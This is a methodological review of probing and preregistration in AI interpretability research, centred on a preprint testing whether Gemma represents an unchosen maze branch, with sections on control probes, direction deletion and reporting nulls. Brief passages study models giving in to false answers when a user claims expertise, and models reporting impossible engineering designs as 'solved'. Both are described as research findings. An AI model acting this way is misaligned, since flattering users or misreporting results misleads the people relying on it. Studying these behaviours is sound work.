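Mehrafarin and Konstas had to rule out a vector's position in the reasoning as a cue, which no text classifier would reveal. They had two models solve problems step by step and recorded a vector at every token of the reasoning. They then inserted each vector into a separate run in which the model had to answer at once, and labelled the vector by whether this run gave the right answer. Their probes predicted the label from the vector. But vectors from early in the reasoning lead to the right answer more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting position.

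They trained two kinds of control probe to measure this. For the first, they gave each position in the reasoning a random label, which a probe can learn only by recognising the position. For the second, they shuffled the real labels among vectors at the same position, so each position kept its true success rate but the vectors held no other information about the labels. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, the real probes had an average AUROC of 0.836, compared with 0.615 and 0.552 for the controls. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result.

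Position could matter in the expert-phrase study as well. The phrase makes the prompt longer, so the last token comes later when the phrase is present. A probe could detect the phrase from that position alone. For a study of encoding, the researchers should add a neutral sentence with the same number of tokens to the comparison prompts.

### An audit of confidence in five models

Ghosh and colleagues used most of these controls in a preregistered study of five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. One hypothesis was that signs of inconsistent answering would appear at an earlier layer of a model for factual questions than for maths problems. The researchers used three sets of each, which gave 30 combinations of model and question set. They sampled ten answers to each question and labelled the question inconsistent if the answers varied in meaning more than the median for that combination.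 They then used a probe at the last token of the prompt to predict the label, and defined the onset of these signs as the first layer at which the probe reached an AUROC of 0.65.

A combination passed the probe gate if, at some depth, the probe reached an AUROC of 0.65 and beat both shuffled labels and a TF-IDF classifier given only the prompt. The embedding check described above also had to succeed. This gate has a gap, because a probe can pass it at any depth, while the hypothesis is about the onset. For the 7-billion-parameter chat model on less popular facts, the onset came at 5% of the network's depth, where the probe's AUROC was 0.697, below the text classifier's 0.788 on the same questions. The combination passed because the probe reached 0.863 at a greater depth.

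At the onset, the probe scored lower than the text classifier in 12 of the 24 combinations that passed, and tied in one. Nine of those 12 were among the 11 combinations with factual questions. The early onset for facts may therefore reflect only the wording of the questions, as Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge. A gate should compare the probe with its baselines at the depth the claim is about.

The registered analysis used five depths, from 0% to 100% in steps of 25. On average, the onset came 13.6 percentage points of depth later for maths, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.3, which met the registered criterion. But when the researchers audited the result, they judged it fragile. The onsets took only three different values, a permutation test gave a p-value of 0.052, and leaving out two combinations reduced the gap to 6.1 points. They then trained probes at 21 depths and required two consecutive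 depths to reach 0.65. The gap grew to 21.3 points, with an interval from 9.7 to 33.1, and the p-value fell to 0.004.

The finer grid is more precise, since the coarse one records a signal that appears at 5% as if it appeared at 25%. Ghosh and colleagues also fixed the new rule before running it, and they state repeatedly that they designed it after seeing the first result. But the new probes used the same questions and the same sampled answers. A chance pattern that favoured the hypothesis the first time could favour it again, so the p-value of 0.004 is not independent support. The researchers would also have had less reason to refine the analysis if the first p-value had been 0.004.

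The p-value is unreliable for a claim about facts and maths in general, because the permutation test treats the 24 combinations as separate evidence when there are only six question sets. Three sets out of six can be chosen in 20 ways, so a test that shuffled whole sets could never give a p-value below 0.05. Here the p-value would be above 0.05, because the hardest maths problems had an earlier average onset (7.5%) than one of the sets of facts (10%).

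Adding this second analysis is honest because it is openly labelled. Readers can see which analysis came first and why the second was run, and the paper still reports the registered result. Labelling doesn't make the second result confirmatory, however, and the abstract goes slightly too far when it says the follow-up supports the hypothesis "more clearly". The registered evidence is better read as still marginal, and the finer analysis deserves a registered test on new questions, like the one Pagadala ran after the exploratory reversal. Ghosh and colleagues had originally aimed for 2,000 questions per combination and used 500, so a new batch would have fitted within their planned sample size.

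### Why a causal claim needs an intervention

A probe alone can't support a causal claim, even if it beats every baseline. To test causation, researchers can remove the probed information from the model and see whether the behaviour disappears, or insert it and see whether the behaviour appears.

A common way to remove it is to delete the part of each activation vector *h* that lies along the probe's direction *ŵ* (a vector of length 1):

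$$h' = h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\,\hat{w}$$

Researchers then often read a large drop in performance as proof that the model needs the information, and no drop as proof that it doesn't. Jiang tested whether the deletion removes the information at all by training a new probe on the altered activations. The models were mostly small networks trained on tasks such as parity, where the network outputs whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In one network, the original probe's accuracy was 0.987 before the deletion, and a new probe's was 0.988 after it. New probes recovered the original accuracy in every case Jiang checked.

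Jiang explains this with a vector that holds the same value *y* twice, *h* = (*y*, *y*), and a probe that reads the first copy. The deletion leaves (0, *y*), and a new probe can read the second copy. The model's performance collapses if it uses the first copy, although the information is still there, and doesn't change if it uses the second, although the model depends on the information. So neither a large drop in performance nor the lack of one shows whether the model needed the information.

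Jiang's stronger test, which Elazar and colleagues used on BERT, repeats the deletion until a new probe fails and compares the damage with that from deleting random directions. On parity and a task about combining permutations, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the accuracy above chance. Repeated deletion removed between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of network and task, while deleting random directions removed at most 3.9%. The networks had seemed not to need the information only because the first intervention was too weak. The same doubt applies to Bianco and Shiller's finding that deleting one pain-pleasure component barely changed Gemma's choice. Unless a new probe fails after the deletion, that small change doesn't show that the choice is independent of the described pain.

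Repeated deletion has limits too. On a task about nested brackets, Jiang's procedure removed 100 of 128 directions, but deleting 100 random directions also removed 59% of one network's accuracy above chance. The comparison was clearer at 32 directions, where the procedure removed 83% of that network's accuracy above chance and random deletion removed 4%. In larger pretrained models, only 4 of 16 cases reached chance before the procedure hit its limit. Information that a linear probe can't detect may also survive deletion.

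The probe and the intervention also have to use the same vectors. In one family of models, the standard software returns a last "hidden state" that has already gone through an extra normalisation step. A researcher who trains a probe on this state and then alters the last layer's output is working with two different quantities, and no error message appears.

Mehrafarin and Konstas show why researchers should specify in their plan which direction they will insert. On LLaMA 3.1 8B, they rotated a single vector towards a direction built separately for each question, and accuracy without step-by-step reasoning rose from 46% to 85%. When they averaged these directions over a task, accuracy stayed at 46%. They built the directions from averages of successful and failed vectors because a probe's weights mostly point in other directions, partly to cancel noise. They needed the right answers to tell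 successful vectors from failed ones, so the result shows that such directions exist, but not that a model could find them unaided.

In the expert-phrase study, the researchers could record the average difference that the phrase makes at the chosen layer, add it to new prompts without the phrase, and count how many answers change. They should do the same with the average difference made by a neutral sentence of the same length, and compare the two counts.

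## A complete example: testing whether Gemma represents the path it did not choose

*Before the Choice*, a preprint by Sion Israel Sion dated 20 November 2026, reports a gate, a sealed test, a null result, several redesigns and a decision to stop. Sion wanted to know whether, when a language model picks one of two options, its activations contain information about where the other option would have led. The idea comes from research on rats. In 2007 Johnson and Redish recorded brain cells in rats at a junction in a maze and found activity representing places ahead of the animal, sometimes along one route and then along the other.

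The probe is the primary measurement here, and the behavioural test only has to establish that the model can do the task.

### A map with two branches

Each "world" in the study is a small map in text form. The prompt lists single steps from one state to the next and the rewards at the ends, and the model has to answer A or B, whichever leads to the larger reward. Here is an invented example:

| Answer | Path | Reward |
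|---|---|---|
| A | kel → mip → rud → tas | 9 |
| B | vog → nes → lom → fid | 2 |

The right answer is A. The probe has to identify "nes", the second state on the rejected branch, from the activations at the last token before the answer. It chooses among the six states in the middle of the two paths. Sion scored pairs of worlds that had the same best answer but differed on the rejected branch, and counted a pair as a success only if the probe was right in both. Guessing would succeed on one pair in 36 (0.028).

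### Four models and one gate

Sion began with Qwen3-4B, which had to answer at least 70% of two-step worlds correctly. It got 9 of 16 right (56%, against 50% for guessing) and was also near chance on longer paths, so the registered stopping rule ruled out any activation study on this model. Without that rule, Sion could have probed the model anyway and presented any signal as knowledge the model has but cannot act on. A 16-item test often gives the wrong result for models near the threshold, but the poor results on longer paths make a mistake unlikely here.

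Sion then wrote a new screening protocol for three models with about 32 billion parameters. Qwen3-32B and OLMo-3.1-32B failed, scoring 61% and 55%. Gemma-4-31B answered all 40 screening questions correctly. It also met all five competence criteria on a separate set of 1,320 worlds, answering correctly on 60 of 60 two-step worlds and 48 of 60 four-step worlds.

Trying models until one passes is a form of selection, but this gate selected for competence. Sion had no probe results for any of the four models, so the selection couldn't have been based on whether a model's activations supported the hypothesis. Gemma didn't pass by luck either, since a model that guessed would get 40 out of 40 about once in a trillion attempts. Sion lists all four models with their scores, so readers can see the selection.

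The screening limits the result to one model that is good at this task, and to the worlds that model answered correctly. This excluded 1,000 of the 4,800 worlds in the sealed test. Models that can solve such maps may be more likely to represent both branches. If so, the screening made a positive result more likely, which makes a null result more informative.

### A target that anyone could read off the prompt

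The first target was the final state of the rejected branch, "fid" in the example. Before capturing any activations, Sion checked 300 pilot worlds and found that this state always had the lowest reward in the prompt, so a program could find it by picking the smallest number, without following a path. A successful probe for this target would have looked like evidence that Gemma represents the path it rejects. Because Sion checked first, there was no such result to defend when the target changed to the second state on the branch.

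The new target has a weakness too, as Sion acknowledges. A program can start from the lowest reward and work backwards, from "fid" to "lom" to "nes". Even a success would therefore have shown only that information about the rejected branch is present, not that the model explored the branch step by step.

### The sealed test

Sion generated two separate datasets of 4,800 worlds, one for development and one to be sealed. The probe gave each candidate label *c* the score

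$$s(c) = z^\top U V^\top e(c)$$

and picked the label with the highest score. Here *z* is the activation vector, *e*(*c*) is the average input embedding of the label's tokens, and *U* and *V* are matrices that the probe learns. Sion trained 408 versions, covering 17 layers, two matrix sizes, four penalties and three random starts, and chose the best configuration on the development data.

The best configuration succeeded on only 3.0% of the development pairs, about the rate for guessing. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's own answer reached 15.6%. Sion therefore knew before opening the sealed data that the probe would probably fail. Sion could have quietly replaced the probe and still described the test as following the original plan, but instead evaluated the frozen probes under the frozen protocol.

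The sealed set contained 293 usable pairs from 200 families of related worlds, above the registered minimums of 180 and 100. To pass, the probe had to beat each of four baselines by a margin whose 95% interval was entirely above zero.

| Baseline | Baseline's success rate | Probe's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Average embeddings of the prompt | 0.000 | +0.020 (+0.007 to +0.038) |
| Same probe trained on shuffled targets | 0.020 | 0.000 (−0.021 to +0.020) |
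| Text features and the model's answer | 0.195 | −0.174 (−0.220 to −0.129) |
| Probes for the other four states, then a guess between the remaining two | 0.020 | +0.001 (−0.016 to +0.020) |

The verdict was "not met". The probe was right on about 6 of the 293 pairs (a success rate of 0.020), compared with about 57 for the baseline that used the text and the model's answer.

A paper could have used the first row to report that the probe significantly outperformed a baseline that uses the prompt's vocabulary. That would be true, but the baseline got no pairs right and the probe did no better than guessing. Because the probe was required to beat all four baselines, this result alone could not count as a success.

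The plan allowed further tests, such as whether a probe could put the rejected branch's three middle states in order or work on new state names, only after a pass. Sion did not run them. Some descriptive scores were higher for the branch that the model chose. A probe for that branch's third state was right 36% of the time, against 17% for guessing. Sion could have used these scores to argue that models represent what they choose and ignore what they reject, but did not.

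Cost did not limit the study. All the cloud computing for the project cost about $4.24, including $0.58 to capture the activations for the development set and $0.75 for the sealed set.

### A better probe that was still misleading

Next, Sion used the development data to find out why the probe had failed, and labelled this work exploratory. Simple linear probes detected the model's answer with 97% to 100% accuracy, but the original probe could not reliably identify even the state that follows directly from the chosen answer, although the prompt states it. The original probe failed because the label vectors came from input embeddings, which carry no information about where a label sits on the map.

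The sealed result therefore provides almost no evidence about Gemma's representations, because the instrument had failed by the rule for reading nulls. The same check on development data would have exposed the fault before the test, when Sion could still have legitimately amended the plan because nobody had opened the sealed data. Instead, Sion used up a sealed test set on a probe that could not have worked. The registered verdict still stands, because the claim was that this particular probe would beat its baselines.

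Sion replaced the label vectors with activations recorded where the model reads each label in the prompt. The success rate on pairs rose from about 0.03 to 0.688. A control with the same number of parameters, but no access to the pre-answer activations, reached only 0.403, so a paper could have presented the new probe as a clear success.

As another control, Sion trained a probe to find the state on the chosen path and then picked the other state at the same step. In the example, "mip" and "nes" are the only states two steps from the start, so identifying "mip" as part of the chosen path leaves only "nes". This method succeeded on 0.818 of pairs, compared with 0.688 for the original probe, so the 0.688 could come entirely from information about the path the model took.

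The registered test included a baseline for elimination, but the baseline relied on the same faulty label vectors, so it could not have revealed this problem. Sion had already written and hashed a protocol for testing the new probe on fresh sealed data. That test might well have passed, and its result would have been misleading even though it was preregistered and confirmatory. No registered rule prevented Sion from running the test, but Sion suspended the protocol because the task could not distinguish the two explanations.

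### A task where elimination does not work

In the redesigned task, the first state on each branch leads to two others. One of these leads to a reward, and the other leads to a dead end after the same number of steps. Suppose "vog" on the rejected branch now leads to both "nes" and "pim". In one world "nes" leads to the reward, and in the paired world "pim" does. The chosen branch is the same in both worlds, so knowing it doesn't help determine which of the two states leads to the reward.

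Sion also arranged some pairs so that the lines that differ come after the model has read both labels. Gemma computes the vector at each token only from that token and earlier ones, so the vectors for "nes" and "pim" are identical in the two worlds. Sion verified this bit by bit in 1,000 pairs. A decoder *g* that uses only these vectors and the model's answer must give the same output in both worlds, but the correct answers differ. Its accuracy over the pair is therefore

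$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\mathbb{1}[g=\text{nes}]+\mathbb{1}[g=\text{pim}]\right) \le \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Any accuracy reliably above 0.5 has to come from the activation before the answer. That activation could still reflect backward reasoning from the reward, since the full prompts differ.

The first scoring rule for this task would have produced a false success. It counted a pair as correct only if the predictions for both worlds were right, and it took 0.25 as the chance level, which assumes that the two predictions are independent. But a decoder that has no information about the target and always gives opposite answers in the two worlds would succeed on half the pairs, because the correct answers are also opposite and it gets either both right or both wrong. In Sion's simulation of this case, every run met the rule's criterion for a discovery.

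Before capturing the new activations, Sion changed the measure to accuracy in single worlds, where chance is 0.5. The new test takes each family's average deviation from 0.5 and flips the signs at random to see how large the overall deviation would be by chance. In simulations without any information about the target, the test gave a false positive 2.2% to 2.5% of the time, in line with its 2.5% threshold.

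### A failed positive control and one extension

The first capture covered 2,000 worlds, and Sion classified the result as inconclusive because the probe failed the plan's positive control. The control required the probe to identify the first state on the chosen branch among twelve candidates with an accuracy of at least 0.80, and it reached 0.399. Accuracy on the rejected branch was 0.479, which looks like a null when considered without the control.

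Sion had chosen the layer by the probe's score on the rejected branch. Those scores were all near chance, so the choice was practically arbitrary. At another layer the control scored 0.752, and its score rose steadily with more training data, so it was reasonable to fix the probe. But Sion had already seen the result for the rejected branch, and adjusting the probe until that result improved would have been a search for a positive finding.

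Several restrictions prevented this. Sion allowed one extension of 3,000 worlds and fixed the criteria for the instrument before capturing those worlds. He used the positive control to choose the layer and 200 new families for the final evaluation. This time the control reached 0.886. The probe also identified, with 0.756 accuracy, which state continued to the reward on the chosen branch. Under the registered rule, these results could establish only that the instrument was adequate.

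Accuracy on the rejected branch, with identical label vectors, was 0.521 (interval 0.480 to 0.557, p = 0.18, 141 families). The interval rules out a signal as strong as the one for the chosen branch, but does not rule out a weak one.

Two other results from the same data looked much better. In pairs where the differing lines came before the labels, accuracy on the rejected branch was 0.703, with a p-value below 0.0001. Without the other condition, this could have been reported as the main finding. But the label vectors can differ between the two worlds in these pairs, so they may contain part of the answer. In a later comparison, the probe beat the strongest control by 0.186, which suggests that the activation before the answer contributes something in combination with the labels. Sion hadn't checked how well the controls worked on these pairs specifically, and presents the finding as an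 idea for another study.

The other result was that the probe reached 0.712 on the chosen branch in 26 families where that branch's label vectors were also identical. Among 25 families with data for both branches, it was 0.26 more accurate on the chosen one. Sion declined to claim that Gemma represents only the path it takes, because the comparison was post hoc, the sample was small, and the design had controlled the order of the lines only for the rejected branch.

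### Closing the study

Sion considered a new sealed test with about 600 families. If the true accuracy were 0.52, it would have power of about 0.35, so it would probably miss the effect. Sion decided against running it or adapting the probe again, and closed the study with the status "unchosen continuation not detected".

A better reason for stopping than the low power is that an accuracy of 0.52 would be a very weak signal even if it were real, and another round of changes to the probe would have made any success harder to believe. The low power isn't a sufficient reason by itself, because by the same calculation about 1,900 families would give 80% power, and at Sion's prices the capture would cost a few dollars at most. Sion describes the closure as a scientific decision, so this last stop depended more on judgement than the stop after Qwen3-4B did.

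Other studies suggest that the result may not hold for language models in general. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, trained small models to find a route through a graph with two correct paths and a decoy that shared no states with them. After a model had produced one correct path, they measured how much information its activations over the prompt shared with the other correct path and with the decoy. On short paths, the activations of models trained in the usual way shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct path as with the decoy. On long paths, the ratio was 1.45. These models had trained on the task, and the unused path was as good as the chosen one, whereas Gemma's unused branch was worse, so there was a reason to discard it.

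*Are language models aware of the road not taken?* (Zur, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) also reported a positive result on a related question, using Llama-3.2 3B. The study stopped the model at many points in its reasoning and sampled continuations to see which final answers it might still reach. A linear probe on the model's own activations predicted this distribution with an error of 0.11, compared with 0.19 for a probe on another model's activations for the same text, so the wording alone probably doesn't explain the result. The study used only ten questions, and it concerns answers the model might still give, not an option it is about to reject.

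### Weak points

The positive controls were easier than the test they were meant to support. In the earlier task, the chosen answer and the label vectors were sometimes enough to identify the first state on the chosen branch perfectly. The score of 0.756 for the chosen continuation covers all variants of the task, including some where the label vectors may have helped. The only control with identical label vectors was the post hoc analysis of 26 families. The score of 0.521 is therefore weaker evidence of absence than "the positive controls passed" suggests.

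The paper is a preprint, and one person designed the task, held the sealed data and judged the results. Sion calls the seal procedural and says it would not stop an administrator. The archive records four access-log entries for the sealed worlds and 39 reads of activations. One evaluation can involve many reads, but a reader would have to check the logs to confirm that this one did.

*Readable Is Not Steerable* (Modgil, 2026) used a stronger seal for two studies of neural networks that model fluids. The loading program opened the test data only if the plan was committed and unchanged. Someone who controls the program could still alter it, but only deliberately. An outside timestamp would also have helped, because readers have to rely on Sion's own record of the order of events. Sion closed the first study on 14 November, and the random seeds of both datasets begin with 20261114, which looks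 like the same date. The main computing took only about an hour, so the whole sequence from data to verdict may have fitted into one day.

Researchers can also hold themselves strictly to their own rules. The fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* was publicly registered, but the researchers had not committed some required hashes before the first run on the replication data, so they reported all of its results as descriptive.

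Sion changed the target, the label vectors, the task, the scoring rule, the layer and the amount of data. These redesigns would have been a serious problem if the last one had produced a positive result, because a reader would have had to treat it as the best of several attempts. But most of the changes removed ways for the probe to succeed without the information it was meant to detect, and its score on the target stayed near chance.

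Sion presents the preprint's main contribution as a framework for designing such experiments. The abstract reports the failed test and states that the results do not validate the framework, which makes this framing look less like an attempt to rescue a failed study. Sion writes that a new study of the difference between the branches would need the same order of lines on both branches, matching positive controls, and a fresh sealed test.

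## Reporting nulls and checking that a study kept its plan

Sion reported the failed test in the abstract. Researchers can follow a plan exactly and still mislead readers by opening with a successful probe and leaving the failed behavioural test for an appendix. To prevent this, they can also specify the order of the report and the wording of its main sentence in the plan.

### Verdict first

Suppose the expert-phrase study ran as registered, and Gemma gave in on 220 of 1,100 questions without the phrase and on 231 with it. It gave in only with the phrase on 58 questions, and only without it on 47. The table shows the order in which the researchers could report this hypothetical result.

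| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Registered verdict | The expert phrase did not significantly raise the rate at which Gemma-2-9B-it gave in to false answers (p = 0.33). |
| Size and precision | The difference was 1.0 percentage points (95% interval −0.8 to 2.8). The interval excludes an increase of 5 points or more. The test had 80% power to detect an increase of about 2.6 points. |
| Instrument checks | The parser agreed with a human reader on 199 of 200 replies. The difficulty and competence gates passed. |
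| Stages not run | Activation capture, because the plan allows it only after a result that supports the claim. No activations exist. |
| Amendments | None. |
| Deviations | The run used a newer version of the inference software than the archive lists. The researchers noticed this after seeing the result. They reran every prompt with the listed version, and no reply changed. |
| Exploratory | On the 140 geography questions, the difference was 5.0 points. The researchers compared nine topics and report the one with the largest difference. |

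The verdict and the sentences on the interval use the wording set in advance in the plan for a null result. The minimum detectable effect of 2.6 points comes from the 105 questions on which the answer changed. It is smaller than the 4.8 points given earlier for 1,100 independent responses per condition because both conditions here used the same questions.

The entry records when the researchers noticed the deviation and what happened when they undid it, so readers can tell whether it mattered. The exploratory entry gives the number of topics so readers can allow for the selection.

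Now suppose the researchers had captured activations anyway and trained a probe. A faulty abstract might include this sentence:

> Although overt agreement changed little, Gemma-2-9B-it encodes a user's claimed expertise with 98% accuracy, revealing a hidden sensitivity to authority.

Every number in it could be correct. But "changed little" reduces the failed registered test to a remark in a subordinate clause, with no interval. The probe only has to detect a sentence that appears in half of the prompts. "Sensitivity" then suggests that the model responds to authority, which is the claim that failed. A sound version would be:

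> In a preregistered test, claiming expertise did not significantly raise the rate at which Gemma-2-9B-it gave in to false answers (difference 1.0 percentage points, 95% interval −0.8 to 2.8), and the data exclude an increase of 5 points or more.

If the researchers also want to mention the probe, they could add that, in an exploratory analysis, a probe detected the phrase from the activations and a classifier detected it from the words of the prompt alone. Put that way, the finding is so unremarkable that they would probably leave it out of the abstract.

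### Deciding beforehand what a failed study may claim

Some researchers preregister the wording of their conclusions. For *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, the trial of theory formats, Panossian wrote a sentence for each possible outcome. If a valid run missed any criterion, the paper had to state that the hypothesis was not supported, list every failed criterion and give exact p-values. The plan described any further analyses as "a characterisation of a null, not a rescue of it" and barred secondary results from serving as a consolation.

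Panossian's trial tested whether two GPT models write more similar programs when a theory is given as labelled instructions (what to hold fixed, what to change, what should happen) rather than as prose. One hypothesis concerned how the programs respond when one input changes, and the other how they respond when two inputs change together. Each hypothesis had 27 criteria, each checked on two measurement scales, for a total of 108 checks. The results passed 19 of them.

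But one result for the second hypothesis looked good. On the first scale, the main measure of similarity improved by 0.517, where 2 is the maximum, with a p-value of 0.00125, which was below the threshold even after correction for all 20 tests in the study. The plan required an improvement of 0.15 on both scales, though, and on the second, which used ranks, the improvement was 0.069. A paper built around the first figure would have made the result look like a success. Panossian reports the failed verdict first and always gives the two figures together.

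Panossian applies the plan's validity rules less strictly. Three runs for the second hypothesis timed out and were repeated, which broke a registered limit of one attempt. Under the plan, such a failure makes the result "invalid", with no scientific conclusion, but Panossian reports "not supported". The time-outs happened before the program read any data specific to the run, so they probably didn't affect the numbers, but an "invalid" verdict would still have ruled out any conclusion from the improvement of 0.517. Panossian also states that no analysis was added once outcomes were visible, yet describes robustness checks made after unblinding, which belong under a heading for exploratory work.

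In *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, Lucas Pinto studied how strongly researchers must push a model's activations to change its behaviour in a chat and in an agent task. A measure taken before the model generated any text had ranked the earlier models perfectly by the difference between the two settings. Pinto then registered the prediction that a new model, Gemma-3-12B, would show a positive difference. The difference was clearly negative, and the abstract reports the predictor as refuted.

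People sometimes object that a fixed plan forces researchers to report a verdict they can see is wrong. This happened in *Behaviour Is an Incomplete Measure of Reasoning Development* (Lam-Muir, 2026), a study of a small network that learns to follow chains of relations between entities. Lam-Muir had registered a program to classify learning curves. While the network was learning three-step questions, its accuracy on four-step questions was zero at 71% of 1,643 measurements and never exceeded 3 out of 40. The program labelled this curve a "distributed climb" because its rule depended on the highest value, so a few lucky answers were enough to trigger it.

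Lam-Muir prints the registered label, explains that pure noise would produce it, and bases the interpretation on the raw curve. This answers the objection fairly well. A plan obliges researchers to report the registered result, but they are free to explain why they don't believe it, and readers can judge the explanation because they also have the registered result.

### Stages that never ran, and results withdrawn

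Readers can easily mistake a missing result for a null. Pinto devotes an appendix to three registered parts of the steering project that have no scientific result. Two of them never started. One was the blocked experiment described earlier, which would have edited the format of the agent's prompt, and the other would have tested two predictors from another paper.

The third did run, and it compared two ways of handling the computations that a model stores between turns, with 7,400 agent runs for each. The first gate required both sets of runs to cover the same questions, but one covered 199 and the other 200. Pinto therefore reports the main research questions as not scored. The registration did not allow a failed gate to count as evidence that stored computations make no difference. One unmatched question seems a poor reason to set aside 14,800 runs, and a better plan would have included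 a rule for dropping such questions.

Pinto also withdrew two planned figures. The plan included a null-result version of each, but the experiment behind them never ran. Publishing those versions would have meant reporting a measurement that nobody had made.

The paper's register lists all 47 designs in the project and where to find each procedure. When Pinto first compared a draft of the methods with the registrations, the draft cited only 10 of the 44 that existed then. Most of the omissions were probably oversights, since an AI system had written the registrations and run the experiments under Pinto's direction, and few people could remember so many. An inventory is a simple remedy, and a project with five registrations needs only a short table.

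Lam-Muir tested whether a probe could predict a network's future answer to a question that the network still got wrong. An earlier version of the experiment ran to the end during a halt because the check meant to identify the running process could not identify it. That run produced a complete result, with a p-value, a null distribution and a breakdown by answer. Lam-Muir had to permanently withdraw the result's confirmatory status, and rebuilt the experiment with an independent set of questions.

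In the new run, the probe was right 5.6% of the time, compared with 2.5% for random guessing among 40 answers. A label-shuffling test gave a p-value of 0.013. The result is weak, because a baseline that used only answer frequencies reached 4.8%. Lam-Muir states that the new result does not rehabilitate the old one. Details of the withdrawn run appear only in an online repository. It would have been better to print the withdrawn figures in the paper, clearly labelled, so readers could see whether the two runs agreed.

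Another stage stopped before it produced any data. Lam-Muir wanted to track the probe's accuracy during training. The probe could use only questions that the network still got wrong, so questions would leave the test set as the network learned them. A change in accuracy might then reflect a change in the questions rather than in the network. A fixed set of questions would have solved the problem, provided it had at least two questions for each of the 40 answers. Lam-Muir looked for such a set that stayed eligible for even two consecutive checkpoints, but found none in 136 attempts.

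The paper reports this stage as not cleanly evaluable, which is different from finding that accuracy did not change. Lam-Muir ruled out five workarounds in advance, including smoothing the curve and lowering the required number of questions. Lam-Muir also never captured the activations, so no one could be tempted by a plausible but meaningless curve.

### A status for every analysis

A paper with many analyses needs more than one label. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested whether language models work out the intermediate results of an arithmetic problem before they write anything. An appendix lists the analyses one by one, with the status and outcome of each. It defines four main terms:

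| Status | Meaning in the paper |
|---|---|
| Pre-registered | A commit fixed the thresholds and labels before the run. |
| Rule before running | The analysis is post hoc, but Merin wrote down how to read the result before seeing it. |
| Exploratory | The code contained a decision rule before the data existed, but no plan was frozen. |
| Pilot | The run helped to design a later registered study and had no decision rule. |

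Many researchers would use "exploratory" more loosely than this, which is a good reason to print the definitions.

The entries also include details that a one-word label would leave out. In one registered study, a measure of computation came out at 0.118, short of the required 0.15. Merin then registered a second study with a threshold of 0.025. Its word problems passed this threshold but would have failed the original one. The table describes the second study as "Pre-registered; bar set after Study 1". "Pre-registered" alone would have been accurate but misleading. According to another entry, the frozen code required an accuracy of 0.90 instead of the planned 0.50, and Merin corrected this after the first run.

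The table also helps answer the objection that model-building is exploratory by nature. People who develop methods or look for mechanisms often can't name the right measurement until they have tried several. For example, Merin's first test of whether an internal value depends on the operation, plus or minus, failed its positive control. In an exploratory analysis, the probe could read even random functions of the two numbers with at least 99% accuracy, which suggested that the test failed because accuracy could not distinguish a sum from a difference.

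Merin designed a new test, froze it, and tried it on new positive controls before applying it to the original question. One control was unusable because the model made too many arithmetic errors. Merin replaced the model after seeing the errors, and the table also records this change. The new test passed on two models from different families.

So exploration and registration can alternate within one project. The objection still holds for the exploratory stage, because no plan would have led Merin to the explanation. A paper that contains only exploratory work needs to be labelled as exploratory, but it doesn't need a registration.

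Labels for whole studies need the same care. Pinto labels one study a planned analysis of already public data, not a registration made before the data. Panossian writes that the theory trial must not be described as a Registered Report, because no journal had accepted it in advance. A plain description of what the researchers did is often more informative than a label. In *Calculation and Rejection Diverge in Language Models Tested at Known Mechanical Limits*, Yang and Wang (2026) explain that for one experiment they fixed the decision rule and fingerprinted the files before the first call to a model. Readers can then see what the procedure guarantees and ask whether anyone outside the team recorded the date.

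Yang and Wang tested whether models reject impossible engineering designs, such as a steel beam carrying more than its collapse load. Some models calculated the limit, stated that the load exceeded it, and still reported the problem as "solved". In the experiment with the fixed decision rule, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash rejected every impossible design they saw when asked only whether it was feasible. However, that rule applied to a comparison between formats for requesting a full answer, and the results did not meet it.

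The abstract leads with the feasibility result. It mentions that format changes failed to help consistently on new designs, but not that a decision rule had failed. Stating that failure first would have been clearer. Yang and Wang are strict about a smaller matter. They had required a second coder to agree with their automatic classification at least 85% of the time in each of two categories. In one category the coder agreed on 32 of 38 replies (84%), one short of the threshold, so they report the confirmation as only partial.

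### A deviation that relabelled a whole study

The fourth study in *What Does a Harness Repair?* tested automatic prompt search on data in which 80% of the answers are the same. The rarer answer was recognised about 12 to 18 percentage points less often with the resulting prompts than with prompts found using balanced data. Three of the four intervals for this difference excluded zero.

The researchers did not commit some required hashes, the fingerprints of every request to the model, in time. They saved them on the computer during the run instead. They disclosed this in a dated note beforehand but did not count it as a deviation. After they had read the results, Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reviewed the study and pointed out that this was a deviation under the plan's own rules, and that any deviation made every claim in the study descriptive. The researchers accepted this and reran the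 analysis. All 8,426 numbers stayed the same, but five of the 12 claims lost the label "meets its criteria".

The researchers acknowledge that they chose the stricter reading after seeing the results. This is much less worrying than choosing the looser one, because the stricter reading eliminated their positive findings. It is also hard to see how the missing fingerprints could have changed how often a prompt detected the rarer answer, so readers can reasonably give these results more weight than an ordinary exploratory finding.

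The rule was too blunt because it treated a late fingerprint the same way as a changed endpoint. Rules like this give less scrupulous researchers a reason to leave small deviations out of the record. A better plan would specify which claims each kind of departure affects.

### Checking a paper against its plan

Goldacre and colleagues found undisclosed changes in medical trials by comparing each paper with its registered outcomes. Readers of an AI paper can do the same if the plan is public, but they need to read the plan itself rather than rely on the paper's description of it.

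| Compare | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Dates | An outside record shows that the registration was complete before the first data. |
| Hashes | The posted plan produces the published hash, and earlier versions are still available. |
| Endpoint | The first result in the abstract uses the registered measure, denominator and threshold. |
| Models | Every registered model has a result. Every added model has a date and a reason. |
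| Sample sizes | The numbers planned, run and analysed agree in each condition, or stated exclusions explain the gap. |
| Arms | Every registered hypothesis, stage and analysis has a result or a reason for not having one. |
| Claims | No claim in the abstract depends on a failed test or an unlabelled exploratory one. |

A mismatch between a study's plan and its paper doesn't prove misconduct. Readers should check whether the paper discloses the change, what the researchers knew when they made it, and whether it favoured their claim.

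Readers can easily check that the dates in the fourth harness study are plausible. The researchers registered it on the Open Science Framework on 3 November 2026 and finished on 7 November, which leaves enough time for the 53 hours of prompt searches. The same check reveals very little about a three-minute experiment. Critics of preregistration point out that anyone can run such an experiment in private for a few cents and register it afterwards.

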